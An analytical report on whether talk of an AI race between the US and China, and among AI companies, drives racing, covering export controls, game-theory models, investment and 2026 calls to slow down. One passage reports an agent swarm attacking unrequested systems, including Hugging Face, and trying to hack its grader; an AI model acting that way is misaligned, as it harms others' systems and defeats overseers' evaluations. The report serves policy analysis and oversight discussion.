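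In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said a month earlier that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, links the controls to a few officials who knew one another, including Jason Matheny, who had worked on Schmidt's commission and had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, senior officials became much more worried about AGI. Axios reported that by January 2025 every background conversation with President Biden's top staff returned to the subject of China.

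In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* argued for an American-led dash to superintelligence. That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. A month later, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) said that the idea of such a race was gaining influence but had not yet changed military or industrial policy much. Most policymakers in Washington still wanted a general lead in technology, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

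In January 2025, on his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that R1 showed the president had been right. R1 may have justified the decision, but it came out too late to have caused it. OpenAI's advice to the new administration that March mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of every proposal, from faster construction of data centres to looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the advice warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". China's 2017 plan has the same target year.

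In July 2025 the White House published its own plan, titled "Winning the Race". It called for fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres, more military purchases of AI, and pressure on states not to pass AI laws. According to Abiri, the argument for such measures is that moving a month faster matters more to national security than any risk that oversight could remove. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, amid warnings that the country would otherwise lose to China, but the ban never became law.

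U.S. officials have also used the race to argue for opposite policies on chips. Biden's officials cited it as a reason to keep chips from China. Sacks cited it as a reason to sell them, arguing that winning meant having the world, including China, run on American technology. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If belief in a race can support both policies, something else must explain the choice between them, such as the chip industry's lobbying or disagreement about how soon AGI will arrive. The belief may still have mattered by making other policies, such as negotiated limits, seem unrealistic.

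The White House postponed an order on AI safety in May 2026. Fear of losing ground to China could explain the delay, but so could industry pressure or disagreement within the administration over how seriously to take AGI. Sriram Krishnan, one of Trump's AI advisers, had called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction". By September Trump was saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

### The argument that the claim is self-fulfilling

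Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued early, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), that talk of a race was dangerous in its own right, as was an actual race, because either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, including competition for scarce researchers and China's announced goals.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh developed the argument in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which circulated in 2025 and appeared in a book the next year. He finds it plausible that AI could at some point speed up its own development so much that the leader's advantage becomes permanent. But he considers it a fiction that China is already racing for that advantage. In words that Rendall and colleagues quote, he calls this story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If the United States races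 because it believes the story, Chinese leaders may conclude that they must not let it win, and start the programme that the Americans thought China already had. That would make the story true, and the people who promoted it would seem to have been right all along.

"When the Chips Are Down" (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, including Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, examines who benefits from the claim that the United States and China are in an AI race. A Transformer article that one of the co-authors based largely on the paper describes companies and investors using competition with China to argue for export controls, for military contracts and against regulation, depending on what they sell. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told the magazine that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Some advocates sincerely believe in the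 race, according to the article.

A speaker's financial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false or that anyone acted on it. The critics are also a small, overlapping group. Ó hÉigeartaigh is an author of all three papers, and two of Rendall's co-authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already written *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. Nor are the two camps clearly separated by funding. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded RAND and a Georgetown University centre whose staff helped to shape the chip controls.

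The best direct evidence for the mechanism is an anecdote from Samm Sacks, who was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House plan came out. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. An experiment by Lee, Larsen and Wu is also consistent with the mechanism, since reminders of American competition made Chinese internet users more willing to share their data with companies. Neither shows that a Chinese leader has changed policy because of what Americans say about a race.

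### The argument that there would be a race anyway

China and the United States were military and economic rivals before either had an AI strategy. They disagree about Taiwan, trade and who should lead in Asia. AI is useful for finding targets, flying drones and breaking into computer networks, so generals in either country would want better AI than the other side's even if no think tank had ever described a race. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that this wider rivalry will intensify the contest over AGI.

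The timing also supports this side of the argument, because China announced that it meant to lead the world in AI before most Americans said it was trying to. By Transformer's own account, American alarm began as a reaction to a published Chinese goal. An analyst who reads a rival's plan and reports that the rival wants to win is describing an ambition that already exists.

The possible prize could itself make governments race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning of people who expect the first state with superintelligence to dominate. They argue that once AI systems do most AI research, the leader's systems will improve faster than anyone else's, so even a small lead will keep growing. The leader will then use that lead to build weapons that could disable a rival's defences, perhaps including its nuclear deterrent.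 If this reasoning is correct, a competent government could reach the same conclusion by studying the technology, without reading American essays on the subject, and would be reckless to ignore it.

Chinese companies have their own reasons to compete. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and in 2025 Alibaba's Eddie Wu called it the company's primary objective. These companies sell to customers who compare their models with American ones. ChatGPT could have prompted both Chinese companies to compete and American officials to forecast a race, much as Sputnik alarmed both forecasters and budget officials in 1957.

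People who hold this view can also argue that staying quiet is risky. If China is preparing a sprint and Americans don't say so for fear of provoking one, the United States could lose a race it had a chance to win. British governments in the 1930s similarly underestimated the threat from Germany.

These are good reasons to expect competition, but weaker reasons to expect either country to recklessly rush to build superintelligence, because two states can compete hard over drones and chatbots for decades without doing that. Whether the race claim matters therefore depends on what China is competing for.

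### What China has said and done

China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national strategy for the technology, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on using AI across industry, and its most pressing concerns are economic growth and an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this as cautious wording from a government that has not committed to any one approach. The Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose AI", which suggests broad usefulness more than a machine that surpasses people.

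China's chief economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. On that view, a country has less reason to fear coming second, because most of the benefit goes to whoever uses the technology well. The government also has not made a concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state-led attempt at AGI would probably require. Several leading Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

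Public documents are imperfect evidence of what a secretive government intends. The American analysts who believed in the missile gap wrongly attributed missing evidence to secrecy, but it would be equally mistaken to conclude that China can't have a hidden programme because its published plans don't describe one. However, Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be hard to hide, because with current methods it would need enormous data centres that foreign satellites could easily see.

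The spending figures are harder to interpret. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. But Zhipu is a start-up, and Alibaba, which runs its own data centres, said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. Amadori and colleagues also cite the state-owned Bank of China's promise to support the AI industry with 1 trillion yuan, though loans to chip factories and robot makers are not a programme to build superintelligence. American companies are still spending far more, including hundreds of billions of dollars on new data centres.

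In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industry there, says that Chinese developers are racing toward other goals, including making models cheaper to run and building them into machines. He attributes this both to government policy and to limits on what the industry can get. Because of those limits, the American chip controls complicate the argument for both sides. If Chinese companies build small, efficient models because they can't buy enough chips, their restraint is weak evidence of what they would do with more.

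DeepSeek's chief executive has complained that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem," according to a quotation read at a debate that IT Brief UK reported. Supporters of US export controls take this as proof that the controls work. Phenomenal World (2025) judges that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Both could be true if the controls slowed Chinese companies for a few years and also convinced Beijing that it needed its own chip industry. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which American restrictions provoke Chinese retaliation, which leads to tougher restrictions, and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

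That is a security dilemma of the kind Robert Jervis described, and it can continue without any forecast. But the forecast of a race helped start it to the extent that American officials imposed the controls because they expected one. Beijing wanted to make its own chips well before 2022, so the controls may have made that effort more urgent but did not start it.

Interest in superintelligence has grown in China since the AI+ Initiative appeared in August 2025. At a conference the following month, Alibaba's Wu described AGI as only a beginning and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. That October, NBC News reported that people in the United States were taking notice. A year later, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China was not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Nothing Wu said shows that American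 talk of a race persuaded him. He may have adopted the goal from American companies or because of the progress of his own engineers' models, or he may have used it to attract investors.

### Which game are they playing?

Two papers seem to disagree about whether the United States and China could restrain themselves. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon 2025), models two states that each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will build AGI, and winning the race is worth more than losing it. A state improves its chance of winning by accelerating if the other does not. But if either accelerates, both suffer a loss, which represents dangers such as war or losing control of the AI.

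Suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. Two states that choose the same pace are equally likely to come first, but a state that keeps its normal pace while its rival accelerates has a 25% chance. The table shows one state's average payoff when the shared loss is small and when it is larger.

| | The other keeps its normal pace | The other accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cost of 1: this state keeps its normal pace | 6 | 3 |
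| Shared cost of 1: this state accelerates | 7 | 5 |
| Shared cost of 3: this state keeps its normal pace | 6 | 1 |
| Shared cost of 3: this state accelerates | 5 | 3 |

Accelerating raises a state's chance of coming first by 25 percentage points, and coming first is worth 8 more than coming second, so the expected gain from accelerating is 2. When the shared loss is 1, a state does better to accelerate whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When the loss is 3, a state does better to keep its normal pace if the other does, and the game is an assurance game, which the RAND report calls a coordination game. Despite its title, the report says that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain from accelerating exceeds the shared loss, not that it must be one.

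Once the shared loss is large enough, each state's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to accelerate. With a loss of 3, a state should hold back if it puts that chance below one in three. With a loss of 10, it should hold back unless the chance is above 80%. (In general, the threshold is one minus the gain divided by the loss.) A forecast of a race could lead a government to accelerate if it thinks the danger is moderate, but the forecast would need to be much more convincing to sway a government that is very afraid of AGI.

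A forecast can also change the payoffs, as in the earlier two-state game. If officials come to believe that coming first is worth 18 instead of 10, the gain from accelerating rises from 2 to 4. That exceeds the shared loss of 3, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. An analyst who says that the winner will take everything may therefore do more to bring about a race than one who says only that China is racing.

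Restraint is also harder to sustain when governments believe AGI is near. In another version of the RAND model, the states choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. In the prisoner's dilemma above, with its shared cost of 1, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as a cautious state earns about 0.11 more per round from ordinary AI than it would by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the cautious state must earn 1 more. Caution may not earn more in the meantime, though, since companies usually profit from having the better product.

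Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. A state that understood the risks of racing would want to race only if it expected its rival to. They derive these risks from the racers' own assumptions. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. An AI powerful enough to defeat a great power's army would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have more power than a democracy could check.

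In an illustrative payoff table, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (The printed table matches these payoffs only if the second number in each pair is the row player's.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89% likely to race, and few forecasts of a race would be convincing enough to persuade it of that.

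But the same paper has another example with a far lower threshold. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back, which it considers as disastrous as losing control, so it builds. It would have held back if it had put the chance of a Chinese project at 5%. The threshold in this example is therefore 10%, and a single alarming intelligence report could push the estimate above it. Katzke and Futerman would reply that the example leaves out the risk of war and the threat to democracy, which are two of their three reasons for restraint. That is a fair objection, but officials may leave them out too.

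Restraint also means different things in the two papers. In the RAND model, someone always builds AGI, and restraint means building it more carefully. For Katzke and Futerman, it means that nobody builds superintelligence, which promises more safety but requires each state to be confident that the other has stopped. They think inspectors could check this, because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and the economy would not yet depend on it. This seems optimistic, because the companies that say they are aiming for superintelligence also sell their models to businesses and train them in the same kinds of data centres as civilian AI. Katzke and Futerman concede that checking would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use less computing power.

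Several critics doubt that coming first would bring much advantage. In Lawfare, Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson point out that a race needs a finish line and that rivals quickly copy advances in AI. According to Abiri, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. In the RAND model, quick copying reduces the gain from accelerating because it makes coming second worth nearly as much as coming first. People who expect AI to take over AI research would still worry about coming second, since a lead of a few months might then be decisive.

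An assurance game is the better description if both governments take the danger of losing control of AI as seriously as their own leading AI scientists often do. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, also finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. But the RAND models depend on the dangers and rewards that governments perceive, and the first report assumes that both governments perceive the same ones. The 2025 American plan emphasized the rewards. China's published plans suggest that its leaders don't yet see a reward for reaching superintelligence first, in which case the two governments may be playing different games.

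### Talks between governments in 2026

In spring 2026, Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading for the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Transformer cites. At about the same time, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Senator Bernie Sanders had just held a panel with two Chinese scientists on cooperation, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Zhang (2026), writing in May before a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, expected the most important bargaining to be over chips, models and technical standards. American regulators had tightened restrictions on electronics-testing laboratories in mainland China and Hong Kong on 30 April, and Beijing had protested.

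The autumn's diplomacy did not produce a common position on regulation. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Governments also took up the idea of an incident hotline, which could help them avoid mistaking an accident or a third party's attack for a deliberate strike by a rival. But neither government would learn from it whether the other was holding back on superintelligence, which each needs to know in an assurance game.

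Britain's proposal comes closer to that. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The United States and China both belong to the G20. Disclosure and independent checks could give each country some evidence of the other's restraint if they covered the most advanced training projects, which governments and companies have the strongest reasons to hide. In early December 2026 the compact was still a proposal.

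### The four questions

Beliefs about the race could affect whether either government attempts an all-out sprint to superintelligence, and how much danger it accepts in doing so, but only if both governments see the shared danger as large. If they see it as small, each will accelerate regardless of what it hears about the other. Beliefs could not end the competition over chips, weapons and commercial models, which has other causes.

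Many people in Washington who could act on the race claim believed it, though they didn't all understand the race in the same way. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by Paul Triolo in The Cairo Review, describes a winner-takes-all view that took hold among policymakers and most think tanks. Biden's senior officials worried about AGI, while some of Trump's advisers think of the race as a contest for market share. There is no good public evidence that China's leaders believe they are in a race to superintelligence, although the heads of some Chinese companies may.

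The chip controls are the clearest case of the United States acting because of the claim that it is in a race with China, since the officials who imposed them said they wanted to stay ahead. But keeping advanced chips from a rival's military would have been reason enough for some of the controls. The claim probably did less to cause deregulation. Technology companies had wanted lighter rules for years, and Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI before anyone could cite DeepSeek's R1 in support of doing so.

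American controls have probably made the claim truer in the sense of a general technological rivalry, because they gave China more reason to replace American technology and to retaliate. The claim that the two countries are racing to superintelligence has not yet been self-fulfilling, so far as anyone outside the Chinese government can tell. If Beijing began to concentrate its computing power in one large project, satellites would probably reveal the data centres, but it would take Chinese records of how the leaders made the decision to show that American talk of a race had caused it.

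## AI companies racing each other, and the 2026 calls to slow down

The companies building the most advanced AI forecast that if they do not build it, someone less careful will. Founders have used this forecast to justify starting new AI companies, and each new company has given the others another rival to worry about. In September 2026 the leaders of four of these companies publicly agreed that development should slow down. That makes autumn 2026 the best test so far of whether people in a race can persuade each other to stop racing.

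### "Someone other than Google"

OpenAI began as an answer to Google, which had bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to his future co-founder Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, according to emails made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. If it was going to happen anyway, Altman thought, "it would be good for someone other than google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a nonprofit and support regulation. When the founders publicly announced OpenAI that December, they named no rival and wrote that a leading research institution should be able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest.

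OpenAI's founding immediately made the competition for researchers fiercer. In December 2015 Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits huge counter-offers, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote that OpenAI must hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

By 2017 OpenAI's founders were also worried about each other. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that although he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, the control he wanted over OpenAI could make him a dictator too. Musk left the board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he incorporated a competitor, xAI, the same month.

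A group that had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains the reasoning in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that many actors can build powerful AI, so the size of the danger depends on how they build it, and a careful company could make the whole industry safer. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he stated the forecast more bluntly, writing that not building the technology either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Amodei wrote both essays years after he helped found the company, and he has an interest in defending it. The OpenAI emails are better evidence of motive because the people who wrote them were still deciding what to do and did not expect the public to read them.

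A founder can be right that someone less careful would build AI and still do harm by joining in. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds AGI first, and its only rival has a 15% chance. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 15%. If it enters and is equally likely to be first, the risk falls to 10%. But if competition makes both companies hurry and adds five percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk is 15% again and AGI arrives sooner. If hurrying adds more than five points, the careful company's entry makes a catastrophe more likely.

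Several founders have also made this argument about one another. If each of three companies believes it is more careful than the other two, at most one is right, but all three have a reason to enter.

There is fairly good evidence that new companies pushed their rivals to move faster. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's management reportedly declared a "code red", and in April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Once a rival had gone ahead, holding back achieved much less. It is harder to know how much later this would have happened without OpenAI, since Google already had the researchers, the computers and much of the underlying science.

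### The race to the top

Amodei calls his answer to the problem of haste a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that other companies can use them, and it tries to make responsible practices an advantage in hiring and sales. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

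In the example above, if a careful company persuaded its rival to cut its risk from 15% to 9%, the average would fall to 7%. Even if haste then added five points to both companies' risk, the average would be 12%, still better than if the careful company had stayed out. The strategy therefore depends on whether a company's example lowers its rivals' risk by more than the added competition raises it.

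Amodei admits that the two effects are linked. The race to the top works better for a company in the lead, because it has more influence over the others, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead to stay true to its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall. He doesn't estimate the size of either effect, and an outsider would find it difficult to do so because rivals adopt safety practices for many reasons, including lawsuits, regulation and their own employees' fears.

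### Why the money keeps coming

Building advanced AI takes so much money that the race depends on investors' beliefs as well as founders'. Two economic models from 2026 describe how investors' beliefs affect the outcome. *The AI investment race*, a working paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, treats the AI boom as a contest in which a few winners take most of the revenue. Its conclusions are the researchers' own, not the bank's.

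A simple contest shows why companies overspend. Suppose two companies compete for $100 billion in future profits, and each one's share equals its share of their combined spending. If both spend $20 billion, each gets $50 billion. If one spends $25 billion, it gets about $55.6 billion, gaining $5.6 billion for an extra $5 billion. Its rival loses the same $5.6 billion and so has a reason to spend more too. Spending settles at $25 billion each, and each company still gets $50 billion, so the additional $10 billion is wasted from their point of view.

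In this example, a forecast of a larger prize can make it worthwhile to spend more than $25 billion, but no forecast about the rival's spending can. If both companies come to expect $200 billion in profits, each will spend $50 billion. Talk of a winner taking everything can therefore drive up investment even among companies that already know what their rivals are doing.

The BIS paper has a much fuller model, fitted to company accounts and disclosed deals. It estimates that companies are investing about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, or roughly three times as much if demand responds less to price. Companies commit early to gain a head start, often with debt or by taking stakes in one another, and this makes a crash more likely. AI hardware has few other uses, so companies forced to sell it in a crash would get little for it, and one company's failure could spread to its investors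 and suppliers. The boom can last only if the technology turns out to be very productive. The paper compares this boom to earlier investment manias, from canals and railways to dotcoms.

*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) shows that an investment boom can change the economy permanently even if it ends badly. In his model, AI capital such as a data centre does work that people used to do. More income then goes to the owners of capital, who save a larger share of it as they get richer. Their saving lowers the interest rate, which supports a larger stock of capital. As a result, the economy can settle at either a low or a high level of capital.

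The table gives a simplified version with invented numbers. The present stock of capital is 100, and 5% of the capital wears out each year. Owners also require interest of 6% divided by (1 + K/100), where K is the stock, so they accept a lower return as K grows.

| Capital | Yearly payout | Payout owners require | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0% | 8.0% | Stays the same |
| 150 | 7.0% | 7.4% | Shrinks towards 100 |
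| 250 | 7.0% | 6.7% | Grows towards 400 |
| 400 | 6.2% | 6.2% | Stays the same |

The payout stops falling at 7% for a while because AI capital supplies additional labour for the other capital to work with. Once the capital stock passes 200, it can therefore keep growing towards 400 on its own. Investors who price capital correctly will never take it from 100 to 200. It gets there only if investors overestimate the return on AI for long enough. They then pay too much for AI companies, the high prices encourage construction, and they gradually correct the mistake as results disappoint. If the correction comes when the stock is 150, the boom unwinds, but if it comes at 250, share prices fall while the data centres remain worth keeping, and the stock continues to 400. Workers end up with higher wages but a smaller share of total income, while the investors who paid for the boom bear the losses.

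This self-fulfilling forecast is unusual because the belief that persuades investors is false. They expect AI capital to earn exceptional returns, and it doesn't, but their investment makes the broader forecast come true, that AI will do much of the economy's work. Caballero shows that this is possible, but not that it is happening. AI chips also become outdated within a few years, unlike canals and railway embankments, so much of the capital might not survive a long slump. The two papers are compatible, since companies can waste a lot of money and still leave behind an economy with far more AI in it.

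### September 2026

Concern about speed had been growing inside the companies for months. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter in July asking the US government to develop ways to pace AI development. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist said that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend.

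In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

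He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He wrote that studying them for this purpose would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He now believed that an extra year or two of work on better models could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's.
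2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and look for ways to verify them.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and made the rest depend on others. He asked Washington for an exemption from antitrust law, which can prohibit competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. He thought the easiest international agreement would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A shared system for testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

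*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the replies came within hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and said in an interview released the same day that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Altman also promised to bring in embedded evaluators and said OpenAI could address safety without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption.

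Such statements ought to help in an assurance game, because on 12 September each company heard its main competitors say publicly that they wanted to hold back. But the companies gave up almost nothing by saying so. A company that meant to keep racing would also have had a reason to say it, since it would have liked its rivals to slow down.

President Trump was not persuaded. The next day he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. He said guardrails were possible but complained that "negative forces" were warning about things that would not happen.

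### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

Anthropic quickly carried out part of its promise. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating advanced AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and talk directly to employees, whereas outside testers have usually seen only a finished model. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet agreed on what evaluators should be allowed to see, how they should report it, or who should pay them.

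In October, Anthropic gave similar access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess, and names the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as another partner. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six employees equipment and office space but kept the right to remove some sensitive findings from what they published.

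A company that slows down needs to know that its competitors are doing the same. Evaluators embedded in each company could confirm this without revealing how any company trains its models, though the evaluators do not slow anything down themselves.

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives: Amodei, Musk, Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the accord asks for. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent outsider should then assess those controls, and an independent committee of the company's board should oversee everyone involved.

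The companies agreed to the accord seventeen days after Amodei's essay. It is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. It partly covers Amodei's first step, but it doesn't require companies to give outside auditors the same access as employees. None of its four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, which would be considerably harder to agree to than outside checks. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

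In November, Amodei went further in Part 2, proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and, more generally, provide for pacing the most advanced AI. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

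### Has anyone slowed down?

The best measurement comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

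The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the test results, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. When an embedded evaluator cannot publish the main evidence, rival companies can check little for themselves.

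METR's work began before Amodei's essay and ended only weeks after it, so it can't show whether the essay changed Anthropic's course. It does show that the company calling for a slower pace was speeding up at the time. That November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that publicly available models were also quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, though this progress was becoming harder to measure. If the companies began to slow in September, the effect might take months to appear, because models released in the autumn came largely from earlier work. By early December no company had shown that it had slowed.

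### Who gains from a slowdown?

David Sacks, who had left the administration, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the appeal would prove to be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Regulatory capture here means established companies obtaining rules that protect them from competition. The suspicion is reasonable. A company that can spend a billion dollars on evaluation can survive rules that would ruin a smaller one, and a slower race would save all the leading companies money if they really are overinvesting. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a warning that its products may soon be powerful enough to take over the internet has some value as advertising.

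However, Sacks's dare is a poor test of sincerity, because a company that prefers a slower race will keep racing if it expects the others to, just as a bluffing company would. A better test is whether a company accepts inspection and binding limits that apply to it as well as its rivals. Anthropic has accepted more inspection than it had to, but its power to remove evidence from METR's report weakens that inspection, and nobody has yet offered it a binding limit to accept.

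The objection that slowing down helps China is harder to answer, and Amodei accepts part of it. He wrote that American companies could slow only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, or those projects would pull ahead. Suppose the lead is six months. If American companies halve their pace and Chinese companies keep theirs, the lead disappears after a year. By then the slowdown has delayed American progress by six months, at most half of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. He would also have to estimate the lead correctly. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

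If Anthropic's pace has doubled, halving it would only return the company to its pace in 2024 and 2025, when it was still seen as making progress. But the forecast of a Chinese sprint now limits how much even the Americans who want to slow down think they can, whether or not China is sprinting.

### The four questions

Beliefs could change how quickly the companies develop AI and how much risk they take. If the leading companies would all prefer a slower race, each needs confidence that the others will slow down, which inspections could provide. If any of them would rather race while the others hold back, only enforceable limits will slow the race. The companies had not slowed down by December, which fits both possibilities. In either case, how much investors spend depends on how much they think winning is worth.

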